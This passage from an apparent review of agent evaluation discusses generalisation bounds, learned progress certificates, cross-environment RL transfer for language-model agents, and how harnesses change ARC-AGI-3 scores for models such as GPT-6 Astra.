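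If researchers know the new distribution, they can often reweight the old results. Suppose a robot scores 0.95 in warehouses with wide aisles and 0.50 in those with narrow aisles. If 10% of the test warehouses have narrow aisles, its average is 0.905. If 40% of the new warehouses do, its expected score is 0.77, provided that the warehouses are otherwise similar. The new estimate is less precise, however, because a test of 200 warehouses would include only about 20 with narrow aisles, and the interval for their average is ±0.30.

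Sometimes researchers know only a limit on how much the distribution of environments will change. Majumdar and colleagues extend their bound to every distribution D′ whose KL divergence from the training distribution D is at most B. They trained the ground robot among mostly narrow cylinders and tested it among cylinders with an average radius 11 centimetres larger. With B = 0.0819 and 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, and the estimated rate was 91.8%. Training on 5,000 environments from the new distribution would have guaranteed 89.0%.

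Rare failures are especially sensitive to such a change. If the failure rate is c under D and c′ under D′, the limit on the divergence implies

c′ ln(c′/c) + (1 − c′) ln((1 − c′)/(1 − c)) ≤ B.

With c = 0.01 and B = 0.0819, c′ can be as high as about 0.072. A shift of the size in the cylinder experiment could therefore raise the failure rate from 1% to about 7%. Researchers also have to justify their value of B, which they can't do using the test results from D.

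If the new distribution includes environments that had no chance of appearing in the old one, the KL divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Sampling more environments from the old distribution wouldn't help, because testing a robot in even 10,000 warehouses with flat floors wouldn't show how well it handles ramps.

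## Checking an agent's path with a learned certificate

A success rate doesn't show where a failed run went wrong, even if it is measured across many environments. In June 2026, Subramanian and colleagues proposed checking an agent's whole path instead of only its result. They train a neural network to measure progress along example runs of a few tasks, then count how often a new agent fails to make progress on other tasks.

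They object that the usual practice of counting successes takes many tests and doesn't identify the actions that caused a failure.

Their claim that there was no earlier principled method for comparing agents is too strong. PAC-Bayes bounds for robots in new environments date from 2018. Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021), in *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, presented learning algorithms with probabilistic guarantees of safe behaviour in unseen environments. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a limited number of runs to calculate a lower bound on a policy's performance in each sampled task, then combines these bounds into one guarantee for unseen tasks.

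But these guarantees assume that the new environments come from the same distribution as the old ones. Subramanian and colleagues study tasks that come in a fixed order, training the agent on the first few and testing it on later ones. A bound on performance also doesn't identify the step that caused a failure.

### Tasks that shift by a fixed rule

In a reach-avoid task, an agent has to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. The task consists of a set of goal states G, a distribution η of starting states and a set of unsafe states. Unsafe states represent irreversible failures such as crashes, so an agent that enters one can never leave it. The method also assumes deterministic dynamics, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

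An inductive reach-avoid task is a sequence of such tasks, in which fixed rules produce each task from the one before:

Gᵢ₊₁ = update_goal(Gᵢ) and ηᵢ₊₁ = update_init(ηᵢ).

For example, a car might have to drive past an obstacle to reach a goal. In each new task, the start and the goal are both one unit further left, but the unsafe states stay the same.

*Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and colleagues, 2024) introduced inductive tasks as a way to train agents. Its method, GenRL, learns a function that generates a suitable policy for each task in a sequence. The hypothesis is that if the tasks change in a regular way, good policies for them may too.

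This is a narrow class of environments, with the task number i as the context. Success would show that a warehouse robot can serve a bay further along the same aisle, but not that it can work in another building. But the class has a natural measure of distance from training, which is the number of shifts since the last training task.

### The four conditions

In control theory, a certificate is a function whose values prove that a controller meets some requirement. According to Subramanian and colleagues, earlier certificates covered one policy on one task. Theirs covers a whole sequence of tasks. It is a function C(s, i) that assigns a number to each state s and task number i, and it has to meet four conditions for a given set of demonstrations (example paths):

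1. C(s, i) is at least 0 at every safe state on a demonstration.
2. At each step before the goal, the value falls by more than a margin εᵢ > 0 and stays at 0 or above.
3. The value at the goal of one task is higher than the value at the start of the next.
4. The value is negative at every unsafe state.

The value behaves roughly like the remaining distance to the goal, and condition 3 requires it to keep decreasing from one task to the next. The paper's formula for condition 3 compares the goals of the two tasks, but its explanation and training procedure use the start of the next task instead.

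If a certificate exists, every demonstration reaches its goal safely. Let C₀ be the certificate's value at the start, which is at least 0 because the start is safe. Each step before the goal lowers the value by more than ε, so after k such steps it is below C₀ − kε. The value must also stay at or above 0 along the path, so k is less than C₀/ε and the path reaches the goal within that many steps. The path never enters an unsafe state, because unsafe states have negative values.

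If the values along a demonstration are 4.5, 3.2, 2.1 and 0.9, and ε = 1, then the last state must be the goal, because one more step before the goal would bring the value below −0.1.

The proof doesn't use condition 3, so an agent can complete every task while violating it.

### Training the network and counting violations

Subramanian and colleagues get their demonstrations from an oracle, a planning program that generates many paths for the training tasks. They label each path by whether it reaches the goal or hits something unsafe. They leave out paths that do neither, because a longer run might have succeeded.

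The network then learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its values violate the conditions. As Subramanian and colleagues write it, the loss adds up four kinds of penalty:

| Condition | Penalty | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | max{0, −C(s, i)} | Each safe state |
| 2 | max{0, C(next state, i) + εᵢ − C(s, i)} | Each step between two safe states |
| 3 | max{0, C(start of task i + 1, i + 1) + εᵢ − C(goal of task i, i)} | Each pair of consecutive tasks |
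| 4 | max{0, C(s, i)} | Each unsafe state |

Two adjustable weights scale the penalties for conditions 1 and 4. In the example with ε = 1, a fall from 3.2 to 2.1 incurs no penalty, while a fall from 3.2 to 3.0 incurs a penalty of 3.0 + 1 − 3.2 = 0.8.

The network is an LSTM, and it trains on sequences that join one demonstration from each training task in order. An LSTM keeps a memory of earlier inputs, so its output for a state can depend on how the agent got there, even though C is defined as a function of only the state and the task number.

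To evaluate a new agent, Subramanian and colleagues run it on unseen tasks and count the states on its paths where the trained network's values violate a condition. Suppose each step should lower the value by at least 0.05, and the values along one path are 0.60, 0.52, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.30. Only the rise from 0.52 to 0.55 violates the condition, so the violation rate is one state in five, or 20%. The researchers conclude that agents with lower violation rates generalise better.

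### The experiments

The main experiments use three environments, each with its own sequences of tasks:

| Environment | What the agent controls | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | A car on a flat surface | 5 | 15 |
| Reacher | A robot arm with two links | 4 | 6 |
| Fetch-Reach | A robot arm with seven joints | 4 | 6 |

In the Car environment, the start, the goal or both change from task to task. The researchers ran each experiment 10 times and tested Car and Fetch-Reach with and without an obstacle.

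The researchers compared ten algorithms. Four were standard: PPO and three versions of ARS, which improves a policy by trying random changes to it. The other six were designed to generalise. GenRL and PSMP use the regular structure of the tasks, MAML and VariBAD are meta-learning methods, and C-Learning and HER take the goal as an input. All ten trained on the same tasks, and for each sequence the researchers evaluated them with the same certificate. Two of the three researchers had helped develop GenRL, which was designed for this kind of sequence.

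In every experiment, lower violation rates correlated with solving more unseen tasks. PPO and ARS did poorly throughout, while GenRL and VariBAD had consistently low violation rates when there was no obstacle. With an obstacle, most algorithms solved few tasks, and some runs had violation rates above 90%. Results were similarly poor for a simplified car with two coordinates, so the difficulty doesn't seem to come from the number of dimensions.

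*Certification-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Zikelic and Bansal, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives exact violation rates for tasks without obstacles. One agent passed none of 15 unseen tasks and had a violation rate of 92.93%, while another passed all 15 and had a rate of 4.83%. But the pass counts and violation rates had to agree, because that version counted a task as passed if the agent's violation rate on it was low enough. The 2026 version makes a fairer comparison by counting the tasks that agents solved.

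Even there, when there is an obstacle, part of the agreement comes from how violations are counted, because every step after a collision counts as one. A car that crashes on the third step of a 30-step episode has a violation rate of at least 90%, whatever the network outputs.

Subramanian and colleagues describe the correlation as strong but don't give a coefficient. Some algorithms in the comparison fail almost everywhere, so even a crude measure of progress might correlate well with success. In the Car tasks without an obstacle, one could count the steps that bring the car closer to the goal, which requires no demonstrations or training. The researchers don't compare their certificate with such a measure.

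### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the demonstrations, not the agent under test, and the researchers already know which demonstrations succeed because they labelled them. The proof would also apply to a new agent's path if that path met the conditions all the way to the goal, but by then the researchers would have seen the agent reach it.

A violation also doesn't mean that the agent has failed. Suppose all the successful demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left. One agent passes it on the right and reaches the goal in 20 steps, but the network's value rises on 8 of them. Another follows the usual route but stops just short of the goal, violating a condition on one of its 20 steps. The first agent would have a violation rate of 40% and the second a rate of 5%, even though only the first solved the task.

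In the 2025 experiments, agents typically had higher violation rates when Subramanian and colleagues trained the certificates on the planner's paths than when they trained them on paths from the agent's own algorithm. This suggests that the rate partly measures how closely an agent's paths resemble those used to train the certificate. Using one certificate for all ten algorithms makes the comparison more even but still favours agents that move like the planner.

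Good demonstrations can conflict with each other. If one successful path moves from state A to state B and another moves from B to A, no function can decrease along both. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs high-quality demonstrations that represent the wider set of tasks, and that these may not be available in complex or poorly understood environments.

Random dynamics would also distort the count. If a car's wheels sometimes slip, a sensible action can leave the car further from the goal, and that step would still count as the agent's error. Researchers could instead require the value to fall on average, but they would then need to run the same step several times to tell bad luck from a bad choice.

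### Task numbers outside the training data

The network also has to generalise. In the Car environment, it is trained on demonstrations from tasks 0 to 4 but used to evaluate agents on tasks 5 to 19. If the value rises along an agent's path in task 15, the agent may have made a mistake, or the network's values may be wrong for a task so far from its training data.

Condition 3 makes this harder. Each task has to start at a lower value than the previous goal, and no safe state on the way can have a negative value, so all later tasks have to fit between 0 and the value at the last training goal. If that value is 0.4 and each step has to lower the value by more than 0.05, the fifteen unseen tasks have room for fewer than eight steps in total. The definition allows smaller margins in later tasks, but the loss covers only the training tasks and doesn't make the network leave enough room.

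The low violation rates of GenRL and VariBAD suggest that the network's values were still meaningful for unseen tasks without obstacles. Otherwise, even good agents should have had many violations. Running the planner on the unseen tasks and counting violations along its successful paths would test this more directly and give a baseline for each task number, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Finding the step where an agent goes wrong

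The certificate mainly adds to a success count by showing where progress stops. In the path with values 0.60, 0.52, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.30, a developer would look first at the action that raised the value from 0.52 to 0.55. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, a 2026 paper on his doctoral research, Subramanian explains that violations can help distinguish poor progress within a task, poor transfer between tasks and unsafe behaviour.

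This could help with cases like agent B in the pick-up room, whose low success rate in the north didn't show whether it was lost or heading for the old location. The value might go up and down along its path if it was lost, and rise steadily if it was heading for the old location.

Collisions are harder to diagnose. No certificate exists for a set of demonstrations that includes a collision, because condition 2 requires a value of at least 0 after each safe state and condition 4 requires a negative value at the crash. The loss avoids this contradiction by applying condition 2 only between safe states. Because it also does this on colliding paths, it trains the network to give falling values up to the last safe state. The steering error that causes a crash may therefore count as progress, with violations starting only at the crash.

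The experiments don't test whether the flagged steps cause the failures. Researchers could test this by replacing the agent's action at a flagged step with the planner's action, letting the agent continue, and seeing whether it now succeeds. If this helped no more than replacing an action at random, the flags would be of little use for repairs. Subramanian describes the certificates as initial steps and plans to use violations during training to correct the learned policies.

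### Whether it takes fewer tests

Subramanian and colleagues criticise success counts partly because they require many tests, but they don't show that certificates require fewer. They calculate both measures on the same 6 or 15 unseen tasks. To test whether certificates require fewer, they could rank the algorithms by their violation rates on tasks 5 to 7, for example, and check whether that ranking predicts how many of tasks 8 to 19 each algorithm solves better than the successes on tasks 5 to 7 do.

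Checking each step could plausibly reduce the testing needed, because a 30-step path gives about 30 checks instead of a single success or failure. Two agents that both fail a task can have very different violation rates if one stops near the goal and the other moves away from it. But the checks along one path aren't independent, and all 30 come from the same task.

The effort needed to obtain demonstrations also matters. A planner that generates them usually needs a model of how the environment responds to each action, and researchers who have such a model can often simulate extra tests with little effort. Certificates would be more useful on a real robot, where each test takes time and a crash may be expensive, but good demonstrations are also harder to get there.

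## Testing agents built on language models

Researchers who train a robot or a game-playing agent from scratch know which environments it has practised in. But developers of large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, mostly keep the models' training histories private. An outside tester who builds a shopping website to test an agent can't tell whether the underlying model has already practised on a similar one. Without knowing C_train, the tester can't calculate a generalisation gap or tell interpolation from extrapolation.

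A model's output sometimes reveals part of what it was trained on. Chollet's ARC puzzles store coloured grids as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, but the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. Keeping test puzzles private is only a partial defence against training for the benchmark, because a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning.

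A language model can also adapt during a test without changing its weights, because it can reread what it has seen and done so far. Zero-shot generalisation allows such adaptation within an episode. The model needs a harness, the software that feeds it observations, manages its memory and carries out its actions, and the same model can score very differently in different harnesses.

### New tasks and new environments

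Many tests of language-model agents use new tasks in a familiar environment. Zhang and colleagues separate these from new environments by asking how the environment responds. For each history h and action a, an environment E fixes the probabilities of the next observation o′ and signal y:

K_E(o′, y | h, a) = P(o′, y | h, a; E).

A new task may change the goal, the constraints, the starting situation or the check for success, but only a new environment changes K_E. For example, looking for a red shirt instead of a blue one on a shopping site is a new task, while a site where the search box ignores colours is a new environment.

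The distinction is harder to draw in practice. The signal y can include a reward, which usually changes with the goal. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* treats a move from Amazon to eBay as a test within one domain, but K_E changes if the two sites respond differently to the same clicks.

*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example of a test on new tasks. Its method improves an agent's harness without changing the model. A program proposes small changes to the prompts, tools and control flow, runs the agent on real tasks, and keeps changes that help the agent solve more tasks while still solving most of those it solved before. The researchers developed a harness on 94 tasks that the agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, then tested it once on each of 41 other tasks. With Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as the model, the agent solved 28 of the 41 (68.3%), compared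 with 25 (61.0%) with the original harness.

The 95% interval runs from about 53% to 80% for the new harness and from about 46% to 74% for the original. Even if the new harness solved the same 25 tasks as the original and three more, a standard paired test would give P = 0.25, so the improvement could easily be luck. The new harness also solved one more task than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the DarwinX researchers acknowledge that this lead isn't statistically significant (P = 1.0).

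The split shows how much of the improvement was specific to the training tasks. The score rose 49.5 points, from 50.5% to 100%, on the subset used to guide development, but only 7.3 points on the held-out tasks. However, the held-out tasks use the same kind of terminal and checker, so the result doesn't show how the agent would do in a different environment. The split also separates the test tasks only from the development of the harness, and Opus 4.8 may have been trained on similar tasks.

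The same paper reports a much larger gain in web browsing. The researchers developed a harness on 300 synthetic tasks and tested it on 1,260 others. GPT-5.5's success rate on the test tasks rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, counting runs that broke the rules as failures. The gain is far too large to be due to chance. However, both sets of tasks use the same ten web applications, so this too is a test of new tasks in known environments.

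### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of generalisation. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The trained models did well on new tasks in the same environment. For example, training the larger model only on easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated shopping site, raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

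They then trained each model in one of five environments and tested it in all five. The others were SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft), ALFWorld (household tasks) and BabyAI (a simple grid world). These are the 7B model's scores:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
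|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 | – |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 | −3.23 |

On average, the 7B model gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.44 points in the others. The 3B model gained about 51 points where it trained and 3.32 in the others. Each score averages eight attempts per task, which doesn't capture variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to that variation.

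The averages also hide large gains and losses. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18 points, probably because both environments reward good searches, but lowered its ALFWorld score by 10. Training in BabyAI cut its WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. Without WebShop, the average change after BabyAI training would be +1.80 instead of −3.23.

BabyAI gives the agent a list of available actions at every step, and WebShop doesn't. Xi and colleagues think the 7B model came to depend on the list and then struggled to choose valid actions without it. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36. Training on a version of BabyAI without the list would test the explanation more directly.

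The order of the training environments also mattered. A 7B model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.63 points higher in TextCraft than one trained in the same two environments in reverse order. So a complete list of an agent's training environments would not be enough to predict how well it generalises.

### Which training environments transfer

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* examines what makes training in one environment useful in others. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments for 150 steps and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). They repeated each experiment three times and averaged success rates over the last four saved versions of the model.

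The base model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers gave it some preliminary training. From one of their two starting points, these were the results in percentage points, with the average changes calculated from the published success rates:

| Trained in | Gain there | Average change elsewhere | Characters per observation | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
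| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Success rates fell in all twelve combinations of training environment and unfamiliar test environment. They fell least after training in environments that combined long observations with long episodes, which the researchers interpret as rich information and complex planning. Realism didn't explain the ranking, since training in Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, led to smaller losses than training in ALFWorld, which simulates housework. The size of the gain in training didn't fully explain it either. Sokoban still ranked ahead of WebShop and ALFWorld when the researchers extended its training until the gain reached 68.4 points.

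With only four environments, many other properties would fit the same ranking, and the researchers call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive. The measure of planning is also crude. It counts every failed episode as the maximum of 50 steps, so it partly reflects how often the model fails. SciWorld and ALFWorld are also only 1.5 steps apart on this measure.

They also added irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to observations during training. From the starting point in the table, this raised the combined success rate in the other environments by 5.7% to 33.4%, relative to training without the extra text. That is better evidence than a ranking of four environments, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of information, because the researchers added text to only about half of the runs, which also made training more varied.

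The model's preliminary training included examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, so these "unseen" environments weren't entirely new to it. The study therefore mostly measures how well existing skills survive further training. This may partly explain why ALFWorld training lowered the WebShop score from 38.3% to 30.5% here, whereas Xi and colleagues found that it improved the scores of both Qwen models. How well one environment prepares an agent for another seems to depend on the model and its earlier training.

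### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents in games made for the benchmark. The agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out from how the game responds. Later levels combine what it learned in earlier ones.

The score compares the agent's actions with those of people playing for the first time. If h is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed a level, and the agent completed it in a actions, then

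level score = (h/a)².

If people take 10 actions to complete a level, an agent that takes 100 scores 1% and one that takes 20 scores 25%. The formula caps the credit for using fewer actions than people. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can think as long as it likes between moves. In Chollet's terms, the score accounts for experience during the test but not for what the model learned beforehand.

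Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. An agent that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level. A typical person scores lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average human tester scored 48%.

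When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best language model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Opus 5's official score, as cited in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, was 30.16%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. All these scores come from ARC Prize's simple, general-purpose harness, so the rise is good evidence that newer models handle unfamiliar games much better, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on similar games.

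### One model in two harnesses

On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same 55 games in a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives results for both at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
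| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so that the model can continue from them.

OpenAI had described this problem in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each time. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed long records, which raised the score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model produced to about a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's main point.

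The 62.7% score measures how well Astra does when it has to manage its memory through written notes, under the same conditions as other companies' models. The 99.9% score measures how well it does with the memory system OpenAI designed for it. Both scores are for the model and its harness together. The harness determines which parts of the history the model can use to choose an action, so the same model in a different harness is a different agent.

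The lower figure is better for comparing models across companies, although even a shared harness can favour models trained under similar conditions. The higher figure is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's memory system. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

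A harness can also contain knowledge of particular games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with one of these harnesses and 0% without a harness. In another game, it scored 0% in both conditions. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter because OpenAI uses the same memory features in its products.

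OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the 99.9% score as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. To average that over 55 games, Astra must have completed practically every level. By the rule of three, its failure rate on further games from the same source would be below about 5%, with 95% confidence. ARC Prize says the result doesn't establish that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) called the latest frontier model in December. But with Astra already at 99.9%, the test has almost no room to show that a newer model generalises better.

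Low scores on the same benchmark can also be impressive under stricter limits. In November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reported a score of 16.53 on hidden games in the official competition, where agents have nine hours and no internet access. This score isn't comparable with Astra's because the competition uses different games and entries can't call a commercial model.

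### Agents that revise themselves

The behaviour of some agents keeps changing after the model's training ends, even though its weights stay fixed. These agents save lessons from earlier tasks, rewrite their own instructions or modify their harness.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, studied three such methods with ten language models. One method stores lessons in a memory, another edits a document of skills, and the third adds guidance to the harness. If S_t is this stored material after task t, the update rule is

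S_t = S_{t−1} after a success, and S_t = U(S_{t−1}, τ_t) after a failure,

where τ_t is the record of the attempt and U is the method's procedure for learning from it. The agents started with no stored material and received tasks that the same model had failed three times in a row. They didn't receive correct answers or an official verdict on their attempts.

At several points, the researchers froze a copy of the agent and ran it on a fixed set of other tasks (134 for ALFWorld). They also let agents retry the tasks they had just failed. The agents solved some of these on the retry, but their scores on the held-out tasks improved little and sometimes fell. Extending the experiment to 800 tasks didn't change this.

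The agents often learned the wrong lesson. On customer-service tasks, the agent blamed the wrong cause in 53.2% of the memory updates that researchers reviewed for one model. In another case, an agent turned "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page". But errors were only part of the problem. When the researchers kept only lessons they had checked by hand, agents did somewhat better on the original tasks in all five combinations of model, method and environment, but in four of the five they still did no better on held-out tasks than with no lessons.

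Agents that learned from successes improved more on held-out tasks than those that learned from failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a success gives an agent a complete procedure to reuse, while a failure shows only that something went wrong. However, the successes came from tasks the model could already solve reliably and the failures from tasks it couldn't, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. All the held-out tasks were also in the same environments as the training tasks, so the study doesn't test whether the lessons help in new environments.

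A changing agent has no single score because its policy changes with S_t. Suppose frozen copies solve 60% of held-out tasks at the start, 66% after 100 tasks and 58% after 200. The average, about 61%, is not the score of any of these versions, and we can't use it to predict the score after 300 tasks. If the agent keeps updating during the test, its later results come from a different policy than its earlier ones, and the order of the tasks can affect the total.

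Researchers could instead score the update method, much as they compare learning algorithms over many training runs. They would give many copies of the same initial agent different random sequences of tasks, freeze each copy after a fixed number of tasks, and average the copies' scores on held-out tasks. This would help a developer choose a method, but two customers' agents would still see different tasks and could end up with very different abilities.

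### Private, new and generated environments

Private test environments make it harder to train on the test. They work best when they also differ from the public examples, and ARC Prize designed its private games to have little overlap with the public ones. The protection isn't perfect, because the 55 games used to test commercial models pass through the companies' systems. Privacy also makes results harder to check. *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that discover how environments work by writing programs, had to use the 25 public games because the private ones aren't available for general academic use.

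An environment finished after a model's training ends can't have been in its training data, but a very similar one could have been. ARC Prize's novelty test checks whether one program can solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it can, the games are probably too alike. This helps avoid near-duplicates within the benchmark, but outsiders can't run the same comparison against a company's private training environments. New games are also expensive to make and to calibrate with human players, and they stop being new once developers have studied them.

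Generated environments are easier to produce in large numbers, which makes scores more precise. A 95% Hoeffding interval is about ±0.18 for 55 independent environments and ±0.04 for 1,000. Zhang and colleagues distinguish generators written as ordinary programs, which are easier to control and check, from learned models that simulate environments, which offer more variety but need extra checks that the results are valid. If developers train on millions of environments from either kind of generator, a test environment from the same generator may differ from them only in small details. Keeping the test generator private would help, but even a precise score would apply only to the kind of environments that generator produces.

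Reporting the model and harness together makes results easier to interpret in any test environment. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels its results by harness. A useful report would also include the reasoning effort, the tools, the limits on actions and time, and whether the agent keeps any information between episodes. Testing several models in several harnesses would show whether their ranking depends on the harness, but the cost rises quickly. Testing Astra in ARC Prize's twelve combinations of harness and reasoning effort cost about $359,000 in total.
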